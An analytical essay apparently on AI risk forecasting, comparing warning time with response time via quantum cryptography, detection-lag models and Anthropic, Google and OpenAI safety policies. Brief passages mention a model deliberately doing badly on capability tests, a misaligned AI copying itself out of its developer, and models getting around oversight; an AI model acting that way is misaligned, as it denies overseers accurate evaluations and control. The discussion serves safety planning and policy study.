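Shor's algorithm showed in 1994 which defences a large quantum computer would break, though nobody could say when such a machine would exist. The vulnerable defences are public-key systems, which let strangers set up a secret connection or sign a document, and include RSA and its successor, elliptic-curve cryptography. Symmetric encryption, in which both sides already share a key, is much safer. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, expected quantum computers to weaken it significantly, but Valsorda argues that even 128-bit keys can stay as they are. The best quantum attack on them gains little from running many machines in parallel, and finishing it within about a decade would take a circuit of about 2^106 operations. A planner who knew only that computers would break codes around 2030 might have replaced symmetric encryption as well.

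Michele Mosca, a quantum computing researcher, condensed the planning problem into an inequality. There is reason to worry if

x + y > z,

where x is how long data must stay secret, y is how long it takes to move to new codes, and z is the time until the machine exists. Suppose an agency began its move in 2024 and will finish in 2035, and its records must stay secret for ten years. Then x + y is 21 years, and the agency is safe only if nobody has the machine before 2045. Finishing in 2030 would bring that forward to 2040.

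If x is zero, the agency is safe when z is longer than y, meaning that the warning time exceeds the response time. The x term is needed because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them later. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). For digital signatures, x is close to zero in most uses because nobody can forge one until the machine exists.

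The US standards agency, NIST, led the search for replacements. Most of the dates below come from NIST's *Workshops and Timeline*, and the date of the first conference comes from Encryption Consulting, a security firm.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Shor's algorithm |
| 2006 | First conference devoted to quantum-resistant cryptography |
| 2015 | NIST workshop on the problem |
| 2016 | NIST's formal call for proposals |
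| 2017 | 69 submissions enter the first round |
| 2022 | NIST chooses the first algorithms |
| 2024 | NIST publishes three standards |

NIST asked for proposals 22 years after the 1994 warning and needed almost eight more to publish standards. Government agencies still have to implement them. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order moved their deadline from 2035 to 2030, though Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, gives it as 2031. With a 2030 deadline, the response would take about fourteen years from the call for proposals. At the same speed, a response begun in 1994 would have finished around 2008. That estimate is too optimistic, because researchers developed much of the mathematics behind the new standards after 1994, but it suggests that the warning came early enough.

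Evidence about when quantum computers could break encryption sped up preparations. The size of the numbers they had factored was no help, since it could stay tiny until engineers learned to correct the machines' errors. Aaronson compares asking when a quantum computer will factor 35 with asking the Manhattan Project for a small nuclear explosion in 1943. The size of the machine needed for the attack is a better measure. In spring 2026 Google sharply reduced its estimate for breaking a common elliptic-curve system, and researchers at Oratomic calculated that as few as 10,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) might be enough. Valsorda, who designs cryptographic software and does not claim to understand the physics, moved his planning date from 2035 to 2029. This is a kind of trend extrapolation, but only someone who knew about Shor's algorithm would have thought to track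 the required machine size.

Some responses may already be too late for 2029. Valsorda had not heard of any progress on replacing the vulnerable keys built into security chips, and he no longer relies on those chips. DiMolfetta reports that the NSA warns some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

The replacements are also less certain than they seemed. Two of the 2024 standards are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Otto reports that at the end of November 2026, Anthropic released results that weaken the mathematics behind both. The company found no practical way to break them but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. NIST had already chosen HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup for one of them in March 2025, but Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built*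 (2026) reports that HQC is still unfinished.

### Acting without a date

Mosca's inequality partly answers the obvious objection to technique foresight, that nobody can schedule work around a method with no date, because two of its three terms, x and y, depend on the defender. If those terms add up to sixteen years for an agency, it only needs to judge whether the machine could plausibly arrive within that time. Mosca put the chance that someone would break a standard form of RSA at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. Valsorda asks whether anyone can be sure that the machine will *not* exist in 2030, and he thinks even a small chance is too much when users' safety is at stake.

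Odds like these can justify an expensive response. Suppose, for illustration, that preparing costs $1 billion and being caught unprepared would cost $20 billion. At one in seven, the expected loss from doing nothing is nearly $3 billion, so preparing is worthwhile. If the odds are one in a hundred, the expected loss is only $200 million, and preparing costs more than it saves. Low odds like these strengthen the other half of the objection, which is that researchers propose a great many techniques and most of them never matter much.

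Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the best-known innovations of the period and found that these accounted for a factor of less than ten. They estimated that other innovations in the literature contributed another factor of less than ten. Together these account for less than a hundredfold gain, which leaves a factor of at least 220 to explain. In a summary of the work, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the same group attributes most of the gains to innovations that help more as training computation grows.

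A forecaster who had picked a promising innovation at random would probably have picked one that made little difference. The innovations that mattered most could also look modest in small experiments, which makes them hard to recognise early. A forecaster would do better to ask whether a new method's advantage grows with scale. The same finding also weakens the case for trend extrapolation, because it undermines the idea that many small advances add up to steady progress. But if the gains depend on computation, they may stay smooth for as long as computation grows smoothly. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the finding as only weak evidence against projecting past algorithmic progress forward.

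Some techniques may never matter, so another approach is to choose preparations that would help against several of them. Otto describes a growing emphasis on "crypto-agility", knowing where an organisation uses each code and being able to replace it quickly. An organisation that did this because of quantum computers can also respond if the lattice standards fail, whoever or whatever finds the attack.

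Continual learning is a good candidate for this kind of early preparation. Many AI researchers expect it to matter, but its timing is uncertain, and researchers are still working on basic problems. Leiphone's *强化学习大本营新作*, a Chinese news report from September 2026, describes a University of Alberta framework for continual reinforcement learning that addresses the tendency of such systems to forget old skills as they learn new ones. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (November 2026) describes a robot's world model (its internal way of predicting what will happen) that adjusts during planning when, for example, an object turns out to be lighter than expected. Neither result shows when a general-purpose model will be able to learn on the job. But rules for retesting models already in use would take little effort to write now, and they would be useful even if continual learning never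 worked, because users also find new ways to get more out of a model whose weights haven't changed.

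## The case that neither gives enough time and preparation must come first

Writing rules for retesting models takes little enough effort to be worth doing without a forecast. Some writers think developers and governments should also start on expensive safeguards without a forecast, because neither technique foresight nor trend extrapolation will give a clear enough warning in time.

The best-known version of this argument is *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. It opens with a 1968 experiment in which groups of three students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Smoke under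 a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But people leave when an alarm rings because they know everyone else has heard it, so they won't look foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky argues that there will never be such an alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. There will be impressive results, he says, but people will always be able to explain them away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, researchers learned mainly that chess needed less general intelligence than some had thought.

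The essay also questions whether anyone can confidently date a major advance more than a year or two ahead. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the two of them flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but three years later he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading project know even less than its members, so their sense that an advance is far off is weak evidence.

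Yudkowsky once tested this on a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far away. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One predicted that scores on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to, would not rise from 50–60% to 80–90%. Within a few months, a paper reported about 70%, still below the range the researcher had ruled out but much closer to it.

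*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online resources for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes predicting that a technology is coming and will matter as an easy call, and predicting when as a hard one. Szilard could make the easy call about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he could not have told Roosevelt that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. The same page reports that the forecast for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. The expected wait fell from 28 years to 10 in two years. A government with a fifteen-year programme to complete would have had plenty of time according to the first forecast but too little according to the last.

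Even a forecaster who makes no mistakes may give no warning. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay illustrated this with a twenty-sided die. Suppose the last missing idea has a one-in-twenty chance of being found each year. The expected wait is twenty years now and will still be twenty years just before somebody finds it. As with quantum computers, a planner can still estimate the chance that the idea will be found before a safeguard is ready. For a safeguard that takes three years, that chance is about 14%, which may be high enough to start work at once.

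Yudkowsky's historical cases show that experts can be badly surprised, but he chose them for that reason, so they don't show how often it happens. Chess ratings, by contrast, would have given about twenty years' notice of a championship-level machine. He was also writing about AGI as a whole, before METR had measured any time horizons. A policy can set its threshold at a narrower ability, which people may be able to see coming even if nobody can say when AGI will arrive.

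### Detection lag

A developer with no forecast can still test each new model and respond when one crosses a threshold. But testing takes time and can miss things. *Detection lag* is the time between a model gaining an ability and evaluators confirming it. If the lag is three months and the safeguard then takes twenty months to prepare, the ability exists without the safeguard for twenty-three months. The developer can reduce the danger in the meantime by withholding the model.

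Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They place all dangers on a single scale and take the most serious ability that any test has revealed as the estimate of how dangerous an AI is. In their model, a test can miss an ability but cannot detect one that isn't there, so the estimate is never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger, then

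chance of having missed the crossing = e^(−k × d)

where k is the sensitivity of the tests and d is how far the AI has gone past the threshold.

In the main example, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and AI becomes one unit more dangerous at each time step. With sensitive tests, the average lag is 0.5 steps. With tests a quarter as sensitive, it is 1.5 steps, and the evaluators have just under a 10% chance of never noticing the crossing. Setting k to 2 and 0.5 reproduces these results. One step after the crossing, the chance that it is still undetected is 14% with the sensitive tests and 61% with the weaker ones.

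Tests for the most serious abilities are often the hardest to build. When Bova and colleagues cut the sensitivity of tests above danger level 6 to 0.1, the tests missed the threshold crossing entirely 40% of the time, compared with about 10% for the sensitive ones. Putting nearly all the effort into tests above level 6 didn't solve the problem, since it added about one step to the lag and evaluators saw little of the rise in danger before the threshold. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a testing budget between abilities close to those of current models and more serious ones.

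It also lists reasons why real lags may grow. Competition leaves companies less time for testing, and a model may deliberately do badly on a test. Even when a dangerous capability is detected quickly, staff facing a deadline may dismiss the finding as a false alarm.

The numbers in these examples are invented, and a time step has no fixed length in months. Bova and colleagues looked at evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, but found it too hard to infer from them how sensitive the tests were. The model can be used to explain why lags get longer, but not to estimate how long a real lag will be.

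*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) made the model more realistic by using METR's data. The simulation assumes that time horizons double every seven months and tests a new AI model every three months from 2025 to 2030. The cost of running a task roughly doubles when the time a person needs for it doubles. A full evaluation includes tasks on which the AI model's success rate ranges from 90% down to 10%.

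Testing the hard end of that range gets very expensive. With the slope of 0.86 from the earlier example, a model has a 10% chance of succeeding on tasks about thirteen times as long as its time horizon. Bova's threshold is a horizon of 2^20 seconds, or about 291 hours. A full evaluation at that point would include tasks that take a person more than 3,700 hours, nearly two years of full-time work.

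When money runs short in the simulation, the evaluators drop the hardest tasks first. Bova compares two ways of using the remaining results. The first fits METR's curve to them and calculates a time horizon. The second adds up the model's success rates, giving more weight to harder tasks, which extends the usual practice of reporting a benchmark score. Even with large budget cuts, the curve showed on time that the model had crossed the threshold. The weighted score showed this late or never unless the budget was nearly full. Without the hardest tasks, a model that has crossed the threshold may be unable to score enough points, but the curve can still be fitted to its results on easier tasks.

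This comparison favours the curve because Bova generated the simulated results from the same kind of curve. Real models may follow it less closely, since Fithian found that difficulty for AI rises unevenly with task length. Bova hasn't yet included staff time or the research needed to get the best performance out of a model, both of which could add to the lag.

Some dangers can't be tested with software tasks. In a review of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) described supporting a large laboratory trial to find out how much its models could help with biological work. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

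### How long responses take

The comparison also requires response times. The table gives real dates for three responses, two of which are still under way.

| Response | Start | Finish | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's stronger weapons safeguards | September 2023 | May 2025 | 20 months |
| Security against the most capable states | March 2025 | 2028 or 2029 (target) | About three to five years |
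| EU rules for stand-alone high-risk AI | April 2021 | December 2027 (scheduled) | Over six and a half years |

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company was already preparing a set of safeguards called ASL-3 for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and it thought the requirements might become relevant "in the next year or two". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the resulting safeguards. Separate language models check users' requests and the model's answers for help with biological weapons. To make the weights harder to steal, the company limits how fast data can leave its systems and requires two people to approve certain actions.

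Anthropic activated these safeguards with Claude Opus 4, before it had established whether that model needed them. It could not rule out the need, and after releasing its previous model it had decided to have them ready early. This is good evidence that a loose forecast can be usable, since "a year or two" was precise enough for a twenty-month job. But it worked because Anthropic started before its tests gave a clear answer. If it had started in May 2025 and worked at the same speed, it would have finished in January 2027.

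Protecting a model from a determined state takes longer. The US research organisation RAND (2024) describes five levels of security for model weights. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 5 is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states, and includes a completely isolated network and eight independent layers of security. RAND judged that reaching level 5 was "currently not possible" and that some of the work might take years.

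The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants to make level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), explains why the work has to start now. Chip makers need years to add security features to their designs, so AI companies have to influence those designs early. The companies also need specially constructed buildings, which they cannot add at short notice.

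Laws can be slower still. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply in August 2026. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, they will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards, which left companies unsure how to show they were complying. Other parts of the Act took effect sooner, and lawmakers passed the postponement within about eight months. These rules are not mainly about catastrophic abilities, but a law aimed at those abilities would also need standards and people to enforce it.

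AI can change a great deal during such delays. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would grow about 47-fold in twenty months and a thousandfold in three years. Giving three years' warning would mean extrapolating through ten doublings. If each doubling took a tenth less time than the last, a three-year security programme would finish a year late. A law that takes six and a half years would require extrapolating through more than twenty doublings, a factor of over a million.

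### The cost of readiness

The obvious objection to preparing first is that strong security is expensive and slows work down. RAND expects security above level 3 to require much greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience. Under the draft level 5 standard, large transfers of data between the most secure sites would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which Thiergart and colleagues admit could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Experts also disagree about how much security is needed or even possible. Some of those RAND consulted thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A company that takes on these burdens years early may also fall behind competitors that don't.

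Preparing first still requires foresight, because somebody has to decide what to prepare for. Anthropic's filters initially covered only biological weapons, so they would have done nothing to stop a cyberattack. The level 5 standard is mainly for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, so it also depends on a prediction about where the danger will come from.

RAND's advice also assumes that the best models will remain very large, which makes them slow to copy. If a secure site could send out at most one megabit of data a second, a thief would need about three months to copy a one-terabyte model but less than a day to copy a ten-gigabyte one. The assumption about size is reasonable for today's methods. But if Byrnes is right that a brain-like AI could be trained on one gaming graphics card, a dangerous model might be small enough to steal quickly, or somebody might train one outside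 any secure site.

The best reply is that some preparations help against most dangers, so choosing them takes very little foresight. Strong security protects a model's weights whether the thief wants help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI research. It can also make it harder for a misaligned AI (one pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) to copy itself out of the company, and Thiergart and colleagues expect many of the same defences to work against both threats. RAND's experts disagreed about much of level 5, but overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-run systems for security monitoring and incident response are valuable.

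Incident response is useful for a similar reason. When somebody finds a new way around Anthropic's filters, the company aims to strengthen them within days to weeks, depending on how serious the threat is. It can do that only because it already has the filters, people looking for weaknesses and a method for retraining.

This reply works well for basic security and monitoring, which companies need anyway, but less well for the most expensive measures. Level 5 security wouldn't stop a paying customer from misusing a model, and it would be pointless if the developer had published the model's weights. Incident response is also little help if the first incident is a catastrophe.

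### Planning now and paying later

*If-then commitments* are meant to provide most of the benefit of preparation without imposing the full burden in advance. In Karnofsky's general form, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they aren't. The developer chooses the tripwire capabilities and designs the tests and safeguards now, but accepts the most burdensome restrictions only when a model reaches a tripwire.

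Karnofsky would reserve these commitments for serious dangers that could arrive fairly soon and would be hard to guard against. As a rough guide, he looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He counts the lost benefits of delaying AI among a safeguard's downsides, so a tripwire set too low can also do harm.

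Planning can also happen in stages. In 2023 Anthropic left its higher safety levels mostly undefined because it expected early guesses about them to be wrong. It promised to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below.

If-then commitments address one of Yudkowsky's complaints. He argued that anyone who thinks it is too early to act should be able to produce a schedule of what to do and when. A list of tripwires is such a schedule, based on AI abilities instead of dates. One of his readers made a similar suggestion, pointing out that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. If developers agreed on a signal and rehearsed their response, the signal might work even if it was somewhat arbitrary.

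Some of the money must be spent before the tripwire is reached. The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be able to activate level 5 security within six months of deciding to, so they would have to pay for the buildings and chips years earlier, but the final decision would then need much less warning. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, six months is less than two doublings, whereas a programme started from nothing takes ten. A forecaster is much more likely to be right over the shorter period, and a company that activates the measures too early can relax them again.

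The promise to delay is meant for cases where the warning comes too late, and it is the hardest part to keep. Anthropic found that its commitments pushed it to develop better safeguards and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar policies. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly didn't happen, partly because test results near the thresholds were ambiguous. This is close to Yudkowsky's prediction that people would still be able to argue about whether the danger was real after signs of it appeared. Anthropic also concluded that it might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. In February 2026 it separated the measures it would take regardless of its competitors from those it thought the whole industry should adopt.

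## What company policies and laws rely on

To keep a promise about dangerous AI, a company must first decide which abilities count as dangerous, how often to test for them and how far below the danger level to set an alarm. Companies choose the abilities by reasoning about how AI could cause harm, which seldom shows when those abilities will arrive. The test schedule and the safety margin depend on how fast AI improves, so companies need a trend to set them. Hardly any of the main policies and laws require an estimate of when a dangerous ability will arrive. The clearest exception is a European code of practice.

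### Choosing the thresholds

A *threat model* is an account of who or what could cause a particular harm, and by which steps. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google bases its capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, on threat models. The company identifies the "main foreseeable paths" from a model to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one of them.

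One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies the bottleneck method to an attacker's problem rather than a researcher's. It concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic considers a shortage of experts the main obstacle to developing them, since only a few hundred people in the world may have the necessary skill. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of those people.

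Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria. The ability must have a plausible route to harm, and researchers must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and people must not have been able to cause it in the same way with the tools of 2021. OpenAI put help with nuclear weapons on a separate list for further research, partly because nobody can study it fully without classified information.

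All three companies use threat models to foresee how an ability would lead to harm, but they leave open which technique will give a model that ability. Their thresholds therefore still apply if an unexpected technique produces a dangerous model. But threat models don't show how soon the ability will arrive or which line of research to watch.

The companies also foresee different dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a category for persuasion, which OpenAI dropped in 2025, while Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation that it describes as exploratory. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) listed cyberattacks for continued study without setting a threshold, and the company's table of thresholds in July 2026 still had no separate entry for them. OpenAI did set thresholds for cyberattacks, and the first model it rated Critical, its highest level, received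 that rating because of its hacking ability.

Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research are a partial exception, because companies define them against a measured rate of progress. Google has one for models that have made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and Anthropic's is roughly a doubling of the pace. OpenAI sets its Critical level at either an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist, or a model that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI calls the second test a lagging indicator, and the lag could be serious, because three months at that speed would bring fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate.

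### How Anthropic's test schedule changed

In 2023 Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training. It also promised to test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. A rule for how often, or after how much progress, a company runs such tests is called an *evaluation cadence*.

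A model tested at intervals can pass the danger level between two tests. To address this risk, Anthropic designed its tests to trigger early, aiming for a *safety buffer* (the gap between a model's measured ability and the threshold) of 6× in effective compute. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, for example, the tests should trigger at 10. With a test at every fourfold increase, a model just short of 10 at one test will be just short of 40 at the next, still below 60.

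If the tests triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training. The buffer therefore had to cover only the time between tests plus the time it took to run them, not the much longer time needed to build safeguards.

Even this modest buffer was hard to set. To design a test that triggers at a sixth of a dangerous model's effective compute, researchers have to know what a model can do at that point. Nobody had measured a dangerous model, so they couldn't work backward from one. Anthropic dropped the 6× figure in October 2024, explaining in the policy's change log that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about the right buffer.

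The same revision lengthened the calendar interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic had found that testing every three months led its teams to run frequent evaluations at the expense of running more thorough ones and improving their methods. In Bova and colleagues' model, insensitive tests can miss a threshold crossing altogether, so testing half as often with better tests may find a danger sooner.

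Informal forecasts replaced the fixed buffer. The 2025 version required Anthropic to estimate how much techniques for getting the best out of a model would improve, and how well the model would do on the same tasks when the next round of testing began. This is trend extrapolation over six months at most. Anthropic called both estimates open research questions and said it would try to make them reliable enough for judgments about risk, which implies that they weren't yet. The 2023 version had also required forecasts before each training run, including the chance of reaching the next safety level, but these were meant to inform executives and the board and were not binding.

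The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy required staff to judge whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely available ways of improving it after training. A model could therefore pass even if an unexpected method would make it dangerous a month later. Anthropic left some headroom for ordinary improvements but admitted that their effects were very difficult to estimate.

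One part of that policy was unusually well suited to extrapolation. Anthropic set a checkpoint at the ability to perform a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that reached it would trigger fuller testing for the ability to automate AI research, and Anthropic aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly so, by then. Unlike the policy's thresholds for weapons, this checkpoint was defined by task length, so a forecaster could apply METR's formula to it. Going from two hours to eight takes two doublings, or about fourteen months at the historical rate.

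The rewritten policy of February 2026 moved further away from numbers, and the policy no longer has a fixed step in effective compute or a numerical buffer. In the July version, Anthropic states that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers should instead make a strong argument that their systems are safe, using the best evidence at the time. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and must add a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it must add this analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

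This is a reasonable response, since Anthropic had found its preset levels ambiguous, and a precise number that nobody can justify gives false comfort. But outsiders now have less to check, because Anthropic judges whether a model is "significantly more capable". Before, they could ask whether it had tested a model after a fourfold increase.

In 2026, Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for better security, monitoring and other safeguards. The roadmap does not depend on a forecast of when a threshold will be reached, and is closer to preparing first. However, its goals are not hard commitments, and the company still has to choose what to prepare for.

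### How much can change between tests

The right interval between tests depends on the speed of progress. Anthropic gives an illustrative baseline in which a year brings three times as much computation and algorithms that are three times as efficient, or 9× in effective compute. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81×. The time needed for an increase by a factor K is

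months = 12 × log(K) ÷ log(growth per year)

and the results for Anthropic's old rules are as follows.

| | 9× a year | 81× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a 4× step | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Time to use up a 6× buffer | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Growth in three months | 1.7× | 3× |
| Growth in six months | 3× | 9× |

A rule based on effective compute requires more frequent tests when progress is faster. If effective compute grows 81× a year, the 4× rule requires a test after 3.8 months, before growth exceeds a 6× buffer. A company that tested only every six months would exceed the buffer, because effective compute would have grown 9× between tests. Under the 2024 rules, a test was due at whichever limit came first. That was the six-month limit if effective compute grew by less than 16× a year, and the 4× limit if it grew faster.

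Anthropic planned to track effective compute during the first stage of training, but it used a calendar rule for later fine-tuning and better prompting because it had no good measure of the gains they added. If those gains started to arrive twice as fast, twice as much progress would accumulate between tests, and no rule would bring the next test forward.

Running the tests uses up some of the buffer too. After a 4× step, a 6× buffer has a factor of 1.5 left, which lasts 2.2 months if growth is 9× a year and 1.1 months if it is 81×. In 2025 Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. At the faster rate, the old 6× buffer would have left about three days to spare, so there would be no time for a laboratory trial lasting several months unless training stopped.

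The same calculation works for time horizons. In six months, a horizon grows 1.8-fold if it doubles every 210 days and 3.3-fold if it doubles every 105 days. At the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026, it grows 3.2-fold, so if a model can do a week's work at one assessment, its successor might be able to do three weeks' work at the next.

A Risk Report may describe Anthropic's models as they were up to 30 days before publication, so its information could be seven months old just before the next report comes out. At the recent pace, the time horizon would have grown almost fourfold by then. The extra analyses of individual models are meant to fill this gap, and Anthropic also publishes test results with new models.

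### Google's alert thresholds

Google's framework still includes a buffer but doesn't specify its size. Version 3.1, from April 2026, pairs each Critical Capability Level with a lower *alert threshold*. A model that reaches this threshold may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. For later versions, it first checks whether the improvement is large enough to require another full assessment.

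When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google studies how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which will usually involve safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable, Google may instead move the alert threshold. Google may also test more often or change its alert thresholds if models are improving so fast that the buffer has become too small. This requires someone to track how fast models are improving, but the framework makes these responses optional and doesn't state what rate would be too fast.

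Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which mark capabilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. One applies to models that might be able to get around basic oversight and understand their own situation well enough to seriously undermine human control. Tracked levels are easy to confuse with alert thresholds. Google manages the risk at a tracked level for its own sake, whereas an alert threshold exists only to give notice of a more serious risk.

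Setting an alert threshold requires forecasting how fast capabilities will grow. Google doesn't define its levels by time horizon, but time horizons make the arithmetic easy. Suppose the critical level is a time horizon of 40 hours and assessments are six months apart. A model just below the alert threshold at one assessment must still be no higher than 40 hours at the next, so the alert threshold has to be below 40 hours by the growth expected in six months.

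This keeps Google from being surprised but leaves no time to build a safeguard. If the safeguard takes twenty months, as Anthropic's weapons safeguards did, the alert threshold must allow for the six months between assessments plus the twenty months of work.

| Doubling time | Alert threshold to cover the gap between assessments | Alert threshold to have a twenty-month safeguard ready as well |
|---|---|---|
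| 210 days | 22 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 105 days | 12 hours | 13 minutes |

An alert at 13 minutes would be useless, since models passed that level long ago and people would have had good reason to dismiss it. An alert threshold therefore can't replace early preparation for safeguards that take a long time to put in place. Google describes its alert thresholds as only "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. It also says that it may choose specific safeguards when a model reaches a level, because it can't always anticipate which ones will suit models beyond the current frontier. That works for safeguards the company can assemble quickly from existing parts, but it would have to hold the model back while it prepared anything slower.

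### OpenAI's forecasts without dates

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, made forecasting central. OpenAI said it would forecast how risks were developing so that it could "develop lead times on safety and security measures", which is almost exactly the comparison between warning time and response time. A dedicated team would make the forecasts and report to an internal safety group. OpenAI would also keep looking for categories of risk that nobody had thought of yet.

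Forecasts have a smaller role in the April 2025 version. OpenAI ties its testing to deployment rather than to the calendar or effective compute. It tests every frontier model it plans to release, as well as AI agents that are substantially more capable than earlier ones, even if only its own staff will use them. It starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have crossed a threshold. More expensive studies, such as laboratory trials, can follow.

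OpenAI relies on forecasts at three points. It will start work on safeguards if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. It will test a model partway through development if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could be dangerous before release. It will add safeguards during development for models that have reached the Critical level or that it forecasts will reach it. None of these clauses requires a forecast to include a date or a probability, or to use a particular method. If the forecast in the second clause is too low, OpenAI may not run the test that would have corrected it.

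OpenAI left the safeguards for Critical models to be worked out later. Under its framework, the company must halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one.

Sixteen months later, on 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on expert assessments and on evaluations from "the past few days". OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published 25 days later on 1 September, reported that Astra did meet the threshold. With suitable tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

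OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described the update to the framework as a plan. By then OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. The reasons included the evidence about Astra and a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

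OpenAI's threat model described the ability in advance, and its tests found the ability before release, but the company had no deadline for deciding how to respond. A dated forecast, even a rough one, might have led it to decide sooner, though it could also have done so in 2025 without a forecast. OpenAI was able to slow down when the warning came late, which supports Karnofsky's view that a promise to delay is an essential part of such a policy.

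OpenAI has since proposed thresholds that all leading developers would share. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), companies would have to show that their safeguards are adequate at each threshold before going further. To help create a common measure of progress, OpenAI decided to publish how its models' *perplexity*, which reflects how well they predict text, has changed over time. Perplexity is a simple transformation of the prediction error that Anthropic suggested in 2023 for tracking effective compute. A shared measure would make it easier to compare companies' trends, but somebody would still have to decide which value is dangerous, and the proposal doesn't set the exact threshold.

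### Computation thresholds in law

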